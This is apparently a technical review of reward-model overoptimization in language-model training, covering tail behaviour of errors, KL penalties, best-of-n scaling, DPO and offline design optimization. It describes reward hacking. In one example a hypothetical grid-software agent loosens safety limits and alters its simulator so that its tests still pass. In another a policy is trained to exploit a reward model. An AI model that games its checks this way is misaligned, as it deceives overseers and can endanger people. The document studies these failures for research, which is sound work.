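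All of these studies measured scores, whereas the theorems depend on errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise heavy tails in quality and error would have to cancel out. But a sample can easily miss a rare flaw. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 responses has an 85 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 16,000. A histogram of scores can therefore look smooth even if the reward model has flaws that best-of-60,000 sampling would often find.

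Estimates of tail shape are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, a number that is positive for power-law tails, zero for tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster, and negative when there is a hard upper limit. The data were toxicity scores, but the same statistical problems apply to reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1 also produced indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which normally indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the probabilities to an unbounded scale, the indices were close to zero.

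Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 31,400 prompts per model if only the top 5 percent of scores count as the tail. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether small changes in the cutoff affected such a fit. Even a tail index of zero would not show that a distribution is light-tailed in the sense that matters for KL divergence, because the lognormal distribution has an index of zero and is heavy-tailed in that sense.

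The strongest evidence of heavier tails comes from policies trained to exploit a reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agreed that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they also trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack Skywork-Reward-V2. They used an existing method that passes the policy's raw token numbers to the reward model, so the responses need not be meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a bell curve's. A penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more severely, reduced this effect.

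This shows that a reward model can look harmless on ordinary samples and still give unusual scores to responses that an optimizer finds. It does not show that the base policy's scores were heavy-tailed, which the theorem on vanishing KL divergence requires. The heavier tail appeared in the trained policy's scores, and a mixture of ordinary and exploitative responses can have a heavier tail than a normal distribution without being heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

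Hsu and colleagues estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found wide variation. But they use "heavy-tailed" differently, to mean that scores have a maximum and many responses come close to it, so their estimates don't contradict the finding of light tails. They do suggest that pooling many prompts into one measurement can hide large differences between them.

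### Tail shape depends on the scale of the scores

A developer can make light-tailed scores heavy-tailed without changing the ranking. Zhang and colleagues did this by raising the absolute value of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 3 into 6,561. When they trained policies on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, proxy reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

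Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a heavy tail in the scores is not dangerous in itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of tails, the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for bell-curve tails and below 1 for heavy tails. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. This holds for runaway proxy reward, but the heavy-tailed error in the earlier table still makes the highest-scoring responses little better than average.

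### When errors depend on quality

The reassuring results for light tails assume that a reward model's errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate this assumption, and they give a counterexample showing that a weaker one is not enough. In their example, quality follows a standard bell curve. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get errors that follow a bell curve with variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

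Above a high threshold, nearly all responses come from the middle group, because a large error there is much more common than exceptional quality. As the threshold rises, average quality therefore approaches a limit of 1, because the better responses within the middle group need a smaller error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. With either limit, the optimizer almost never finds the exceptional responses, even though the reward model scores every one of them correctly.

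Dependence could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall where the regressional formula predicts it should keep rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make responses worse. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than open ones.

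For a regression-trained reward model, independence fails even in the ideal case. If the score f is the conditional mean of quality Q, the covariance between the error and quality is

Cov(f − Q, Q) = Var(f) − Var(Q)

The correlation between error (score minus quality) and quality is negative whenever the model lacks some information about quality. At an R² of 0.5, it is −0.71. Because the scores are calibrated, this correlation is harmless to an optimizer that selects only on the score. It stays harmless even if the scores are heavy-tailed, because quality must then have a heavy tail too.

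The dangerous errors are the reward model's departures from the conditional mean, and these are most likely where training data are scarce. The tail of the ordinary prediction error is a poor guide to them, because that error also includes the harmless variation in quality among responses with the same score.

### What bounded scores can and cannot prevent

Scores bounded between 0 and 4 can't be heavy-tailed, and no policy can earn an unlimited proxy reward from them. Strictly speaking, the same is true of the scores for any language model with a limited response length, because it has only finitely many possible responses. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range.

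Bounded scores make a KL penalty more effective against rare flaws. If ordinary responses score 2 and a flawed kind scores 4, the flawed kind makes up more than half of the ideal policy's output only if its base probability is at least about exp(−2/β), where β is the penalty's weight. This threshold is 14 percent at β = 1, about 1 in 3,000 at β = 0.25, and 1 in 500 million at β = 0.1, so a rare flaw can still make up most of the output when the penalty is weak.

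If true quality also lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is d nats differs from it in average quality by at most R·√(d/2). On a scale from 0 to 4, a policy at 0.02 nats can lose at most 0.4 points. At 2 nats the limit equals the entire scale, so the inequality no longer rules out any loss.

Best-of-n gets less protection because a flawed response only needs to outscore the others. Capping the scores can still help by creating ties. Suppose the developer in the opening example caps all scores at 3 and breaks ties at random. About 1 response in 740 deserves a score of at least 3, while 1 in 10,000 is flawed. With 10,000 draws, the winner is flawed about 7 percent of the time instead of 63 percent, and its average quality rises from 1.4 to 3.1. But if the flaw affected 1 response in 100, a flawed response would win about 88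 percent of the time even with the cap.

A cap also introduces an error of its own, because it removes real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its reward to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### How much information a safe reward needs

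Even a bounded reward without heavy tails can lead a sufficiently capable optimizer to disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1 and depend only on outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain, rather than how large its average error is.

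Marklund and colleagues compare two uninformed agents. One acts without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies still. The other is highly capable but pursues a reward function unrelated to the true one, and may rearrange the world to suit it. They assume that the second agent does far worse, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two agents' results.

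To stay above the threshold V, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) · D(V, v₀)

Here v₀ is slightly above the average true reward that the capable agent with the unrelated goal achieves. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and v₀. Attainability, a, is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that chance is highest.

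The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose each environment permits only one outcome in a million. A proxy that identifies a single safe outcome is then almost useless, because that outcome will probably be unavailable. The proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in each of a million possible sets, and each set requires its own information.

With V = 0.5, v₀ = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits, so it would take at least 1.7 million human ratings to reach the bound from ratings alone. Knowledge from a reward model's pretraining text also counts towards the total. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because their outcomes are entire histories. For a coding agent, one outcome might include every future prompt,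 log and test result, and take terabytes to describe.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but the theorem is about how many others would remain.

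The theorem makes the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. But reward models are useful because similar responses tend to have similar quality. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with independence only between groups. The factor then depends on how reliably an agent can reach a group rather than a single outcome.

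They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument. If every outcome in a broad group, such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is harmed", has the same reward, and a capable agent can almost always reach that group, then a is close to one and the example's 4 million bits shrink to 4. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on whether safe outcomes form broad, recognizable groups, and the theorem does not show whether they do.

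Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimizes it only a little. They use a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are truly better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy of at most that many bits and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than an uninformed one. The proof does not provide a way to find that level, and it does not cover every proxy of that size.

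## What happens to true quality as optimization increases?

In most experiments, true quality rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern with proxies trained on a gold model's choices between pairs of responses. The main later studies of language models also used pairwise training. Most of the direct evidence on proxies trained with squared error comes from the computer-aided design of materials, DNA sequences and robots.

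### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and plotted gold reward against d, here the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

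The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, a sets how steeply gold reward rises at the start, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The square root is a natural scale because, when scores follow a bell curve, the highest average score a policy can reach is proportional to d. With a perfect proxy, true quality plotted against d would then be a straight line.

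The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), where gold reward is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the peak's KL divergence. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. Six draws would then give three quarters of the maximum gain, and so would 22,000 draws, which is past the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. That formula can't hold for very small d, because its slope at zero is infinite.

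Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the results well in a later run with up to 60,000 draws.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

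Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimize. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare different optimizers. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward. On that measure, reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

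### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Under the regressional formula, independent bell-curve noise lowers a but leaves b at zero, so it can't explain the fall in gold reward. The cause must be either a different kind of noise or a relation between proxy and gold reward that changes as the policy moves.

Gao and colleagues expect the main cause of the fall in true quality to be extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range of the training data, where the pattern the proxy learned no longer holds. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and an optimizer will keep adding length after it stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They inferred this cause from the shape of the curves and did not trace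 the fall to particular features of the winning responses. Heavy-tailed errors, or features that earn undeserved reward and also make responses worse, could also produce a fall.

A small calculation shows how squared-error training can lead to the same curve. Let L be a response's length in standard deviations from the average, following a bell curve under the base policy, and let its true quality be

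L − 0.2·L²

Quality rises until L = 2.5 and then falls, but only 0.6 percent of the base policy's responses are longer than that. A linear reward model trained with squared error on unlimited data learns a slope of exactly 1 and explains 93 percent of the variance in quality. The table gives the average gain over the base policy when best-of-n uses this model.

| Draws (n) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality |
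|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

For the ideal KL-regularized policy, the gain in true quality is √2·d − 0.4·d², which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. This example has no noise, and true quality eventually falls because the reward model fits a straight line where the conditional mean is curved. A pairwise model restricted to a straight line would also learn that longer is better, so it would choose the same responses and lose quality in the same way.

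### Proxy size, training data and the KL penalty

With larger proxies, gold reward was higher and began to decline later. With 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, the same constant *a* fitted every proxy, and only *b* fell with size. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller *b* as greater robustness outside the training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that developers can't always use a larger proxy, because reward models usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

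More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, which gives a pairwise loss of 0.693. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

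Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies with KL penalties of different strengths, and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the base policy, at the same gold reward that an unpenalized policy had when it passed that distance. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained.

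These results don't measure any loss of quality caused by the gold model disagreeing with people. The gold model and the proxies also both came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that don't show up in the gold score.

### How the peak grows with the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

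√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no method of using the data can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K applies to any bell-curve reward. The limit from M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the expected value of each of those is the average. About 2pM of the compared responses are possible answers to the prompt, and the policy can at best choose the best of these. The best of N bell-curve draws is on average at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

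To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks every response. Choosing the highest-ranked possible answer gains about σ√(2·log(p√(2M))). Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, this gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2 when M is large.

The limit rises very slowly. If pM grows from a thousand to a million, the limit rises by only about 38 percent.

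This theory predicts that true quality will reach a ceiling but not fall. The proxy in the proof is the posterior mean, so a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, and a larger KL budget can't make the best policy worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's peak gold reward, the highest average gold reward it reached at any level of optimization. They tested best-of-n and the exponential tilt, which they computed by reweighting the 8,192 responses instead of training a policy. The table shows how much of the variance in peak gold reward each of four formulas explains when fitted to ten proxies. In the rows with noisy labels, random noise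 had changed about a third of the gold model's preferences.

| Proxy, labels and optimizer | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact, tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6B proxies, a statistical test found no difference between the two, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With exact labels, the tests favoured √log M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies. The two are hard to separate because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. Over that range, a plot of √log M against log M departs from a straight line by at most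 about 4 percent of its total rise.

The larger datasets also included more prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and the same number of comparisons spread differently over prompts could give a different curve.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), because a smaller budget misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget could grow by about 2.3 nats based on the upper limit, or half that based on the achievable gain. For best-of-n, this means roughly three to ten times as many draws. The budget advice comes from the theory, and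 the fits test only how the peak gold reward grows with M.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Developers can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It inverts the formula for the ideal KL-regularized policy, so that the policy itself implies a reward for each response:

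implied reward = β · log(new probability / base probability)

Training then fits differences in this implied reward to the preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that this does not prevent overoptimization. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three loss functions and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With the weakest constraints, it peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

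Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the first formula. The shape therefore reappears in a different kind of training, but these data aren't enough to determine which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that fit more than one policy equally well. Suppose the base policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability, one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears in the data. The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives A and B 49 percent each has the same loss as one that gives them 1 percent each and C 98 percent. In a small artificial environment, training with each of the three loss functions moved substantial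 probability to some sequences that were not in the training data.

One of the three, IPO, uses a squared loss and overoptimized less than the others, with little or no decline for the largest model. However, its squared error measures how far the gap between two responses' implied rewards is from a fixed target, and involves no ratings. IPO also kept the policy closer to the base policy at the same β. The result therefore can't show that fitting ratings by squared error is safer.

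### Squared-error models in design optimization

In offline design optimization, engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured scores and want a better design without running new tests. The standard method fits a neural network to the scores by squared error, then uses gradient ascent to repeatedly change a design in the direction that raises its predicted score. The network corresponds to a reward model and the design to a response. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of this field, the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar designs can lead to reward hacking.

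*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects a set of such problems for testing. One is to find body proportions that make a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, run fast, and another is to find proportions that help a robot called D'Kitty reach a fixed location. Others are to find a superconductor that works at a high temperature, or a DNA sequence of 8 or 10 letters that binds strongly to a certain protein. In nearly all practical problems of this kind, the best designs are in the tail of the data. An optimizer that stays very close to the data may therefore miss them, but one that moves away relies on predictions the data don't support.

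The closest match to Gao and colleagues' curves comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They tracked the true score of designs during gradient ascent on a network trained with squared error. The designs were good after a well-chosen number of steps, but their true quality soon declined with further steps. Someone without access to the true scores would not know when to stop.

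The damage varies greatly between problems. The table uses results from *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024). Scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 correspond to the worst and best designs in a larger dataset, only part of which is available to the optimizer. Each method proposes 128 designs and is scored by the best one's true score.

| | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
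|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the training data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Squared error with gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Conservative model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |

On Ant, plain gradient ascent produced 128 designs that were all worse than one already in the data. On the superconductor and DNA problems, it clearly improved on the data. The DNA problem is forgiving, because the training set covers half of all possible 8-letter sequences and every sequence is a valid design. The superconductor result may overstate the improvement, because the "true" score there comes from another learned model, a random forest. It averages the labels it was trained on, so even an unrealistic compound can't score below the lowest label.

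Reporting the best of 128 designs also hides failures, because finding that design requires the true scores. In Trabucco and colleagues' runs, the median design from plain gradient ascent scored 0.134 on Ant and 0.509 on D'Kitty, far below the best training designs. On the superconductor and 8-letter problems, the medians were 0.476 and 0.609, above the best training designs. Squared-error training therefore doesn't always make true quality collapse, even under a strong optimizer.

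### Making the model conservative

Trabucco and colleagues' remedy is to lower the model's scores where the optimizer is likely to go. During training, they start from designs in the data and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. They then add a penalty to the loss:

½ · (mean squared error) + α · (average score of the designs found − average score of the training designs)

The first average in the penalty lowers the scores of designs that gradient ascent reaches, and the second keeps the scores of real designs from falling too. The weight α adjusts automatically to keep the difference between the two averages below a set limit. If α is too small, the model may still overrate what the optimizer finds, and if it is too large, the optimizer never moves away from the training data. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions and for a large enough α, that the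 model does not on average overrate designs reached within the 50 steps. The final search also stops at 50 steps, so it stays within the range that the penalty covered in training.

The correction raised the Ant result from 0.273 to 0.916, and quality stayed high when the search ran for longer. For superconductors, where plain regression already worked, the correction lowered the result from 0.510 to 0.460. In Trabucco and colleagues' runs, the median superconductor fell from 0.476 to 0.386, slightly below the best one in the training data.

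The conservative penalty changes which designs look best because it lowers some scores more than others. Uniform compression, such as halving every score, would not have this effect because it leaves the direction of gradient ascent unchanged.

### Is squared error to blame?

Tan and colleagues argue that squared error is the wrong goal, because a model that ranks designs correctly leads to the best one however wrong its predicted values are. They compared five kinds of model, each trained eight times, on high-scoring designs withheld from training. Lower error on these designs did not reliably lead to better final designs, and the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.10 over five problems. A measure of how well each model picked out the top designs was more closely related to final quality, but its correlation still averaged only 0.26.

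Tan and colleagues' full method, which trains on rankings of many random lists of designs and standardizes the scores before the search, reached 0.949 on Ant. But when they changed only the loss in plain gradient ascent, from squared error to a ranking loss, the Ant result rose from 0.273 to just 0.280. Results on the other four problems improved by about 2 to 4 percent. Squared error alone therefore can't explain the failure on Ant.

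Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) illustrate compression in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They used the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally high peaks, and trained only on the worst 60 percent of designs. A network trained with squared error produced a "smoothed and flattened landscape" and missed one peak almost entirely. A network trained to rank the top fifth of the available designs above the rest recovered all three peaks. On the five design problems, this ranking method had the best average rank of those compared, though its Ant score of 0.941 was practically the same as that of earlier ranking methods.

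Even this network ranked designs less accurately the further they were from the training data, as did the squared-error network and Tan and colleagues' ranking model. Lyu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on ranking error that grows with the distance between the data and the best designs. They conclude that no offline method can avoid overrating designs when that distance is large. This doesn't follow from the bound, because a high upper bound allows large errors without making them inevitable. Their proof that ranking is better than regression has a similar gap, because it compares the two methods' upper bounds, and the method with the higher bound could still make fewer errors.

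### What carries over to language models

The design experiments show that a network trained with squared error can lead an optimizer first to better and then to worse results, even when the true score is known exactly. They are a harsher test than best-of-n in two ways. Gradient ascent can turn a design into something no engineer would have proposed, whereas best-of-n returns only responses that the base policy wrote. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on data without the best designs, whereas reward models start from pretrained language models and usually see some top-rated responses. For language models, quality may therefore start to fall at a quite different point and at a quite different rate.

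Aouad and colleagues' upper limit also applies to reward models trained on ratings. The limit depends on how many responses the data cover, and M ratings cover at most M responses, so the same proof works with pM in place of 2pM. Exact ratings would come closer to the limit than comparisons do, because M ratings rank M responses, while M comparisons rank only about √(2M) if every pair is compared. It is only an inference that a reward model trained on ratings would follow Gao and colleagues' formulas or reach a peak that grows with √log M, because all the proxies behind those measured results learned from pairs.

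The most direct evidence from language models is Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment with ArmoRM, in which training a Llama model on the raw scores more than halved its accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Optimizing a regression-trained reward model can therefore do serious harm. But the experiment compares accuracy at the start and end of training, so we can't tell whether it rose before it fell. Mathematical accuracy is also only one part of the quality that ArmoRM is meant to predict.

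## How accurate must the reward model be among the best responses?

An optimizer mostly produces responses that the reward model scores highly, so errors on those responses matter far more than errors elsewhere. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this as a formula for the optimized policy's quality. They conclude that a reward model mainly needs to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. Their formula supports the somewhat different conclusion that a reward model must above all avoid giving top scores to bad responses.

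### The win rate of an optimized policy

A response's gold rank, between 0 and 1, is the share of the base policy's responses that are worse. A policy's win rate, or its chance of beating the base policy on the same prompt, is the average gold rank of its responses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the proxy is a rearrangement of the gold reward. Proxy scores are then also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but some belong to the wrong responses. If a function f turns gold rank into proxy score, a response with proxy score u has gold rank f⁻¹(u).

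Under the base policy all scores are equally likely, so the exponential tilt gives the ideal KL-regularized policy a density at score u of exp(u/β) divided by the total weight, β(exp(1/β) − 1). Averaging the gold rank over this density gives the win rate:

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

The KL divergence from the base policy depends only on how the policy spreads its probability over proxy scores, so at a given β it is the same for every rearrangement. Zhang and colleagues can therefore compare proxies at equal KL divergence.

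At β = 0.1 the divergence is 1.3 nats, about as much as for best-of-9. The top tenth of proxy scores then has

(e¹⁰ − e⁹) / (e¹⁰ − 1) = 63 percent

of the probability, while the bottom half has 0.7 percent. At 2.9 nats, about as much as for best-of-48, the top tenth has 99 percent.

### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

Zhang and colleagues plot the win rate for proxies that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses and rank the rest correctly. The table gives some values from the formula.

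| Responses in reverse order | Win rate at 1.3 nats | Win rate at 2.9 nats | Limit as KL grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst half | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Best half | 60% | 52% | 50% |
| All but the best tenth | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Best tenth | 89% | 92% | 90% |

Reversing the proxy's ranking of the worst half of responses has almost no effect, but reversing its ranking of the best half removes most of the gain. At a KL of 2.9 nats, a proxy that ranks only the best tenth correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one. At 1.3 nats it does much worse, because 37 percent of the policy's probability still lies outside the top tenth, mostly on responses that the proxy overrates. Zhang and colleagues' claim that ranking the top tenth correctly is nearly enough therefore holds only at moderate KL. If the proxy ranks the best 40 percent correctly, the win rate is already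 89 percent at 1.3 nats.

The last row shows only a mild decline in win rate when the proxy is wrong at the top, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "collapses". The win rate peaks at 92.5 percent, near 2.3 nats, and then falls towards 90 percent. It can't fall below 90 percent because even the worst response in the best tenth beats 90 percent of the base policy's responses. Win rates don't measure how much better one response is than another, so confusing excellent responses with great ones could still matter where excellence is worth a lot. But the optimized policy can become bad only if the proxy gives top scores to responses from outside the best tenth.

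### Noise and the spread of scores

The formula assumes the proxy score is a fixed function of the gold reward, so two equally good responses always get the same score. Real reward models are noisier. The formula still works if we replace f⁻¹(u) with Q(u), the average gold rank of responses with proxy score u, because the ideal policy treats all responses with the same proxy score alike. Gui and colleagues' formula for best-of-n uses the same kind of curve. For both optimizers, then, the result depends mainly on Q(u) near the top of the proxy's range.

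Once there is noise, accuracy among the truly best responses differs from accuracy among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a proxy ranks ordinary responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to a flawed 2 percent of the base policy's responses, with gold ranks around 0.2. The proxy orders 97 percent of all pairs correctly and makes no mistakes within the truly best tenth. Yet the optimized policy's win rate against the base policy is 77 percent at 1.3 nats and only 49 percent at 2.9 nats. A test built only from excellent responses would miss the flaw, whereas a test of the responses with the highest proxy scores would consist largely of flawed ones.

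Assuming that gold rewards are evenly spread doesn't affect win rates, which depend only on ranks. Assuming the same of proxy scores matters more, because a KL-penalized policy depends on the size of the scores. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the ideal policy at 2.9 nats still draws 13 percent of its responses from outside the top tenth, compared with less than 1 percent when scores are evenly spread. A proxy that ranks the best tenth correctly and reverses the rest then has a win rate of 87 percent, compared with 96 percent for a perfect proxy. Accuracy in the top tenth alone therefore achieves less in reinforcement learning than the original formula suggests.

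### Rubrics that separate great responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics, each a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. This reward is not fitted by squared error, so the experiment tests whether the high-reward region is important, not whether the choice of loss is.

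GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. It then refined the rubric by comparing two responses and adding or changing criteria to tell them apart. With a larger pool of responses, it repeated this on the two that scored highest under the current rubric. In one example, two answers that correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric included a criterion for recommending urgent imaging, which only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

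The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "great and diverse" ones from 16 leading models. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base against each set of rubrics. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a much stronger version of the same model. The first three columns of figures give the trained policy's win rate. The last two give the rubrics' agreement rate with GPT-4.1 on pairs of Qwen3-8B responses (high-reward) and pairs of Qwen3-8B-Base responses (low-reward).

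| Rubric | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

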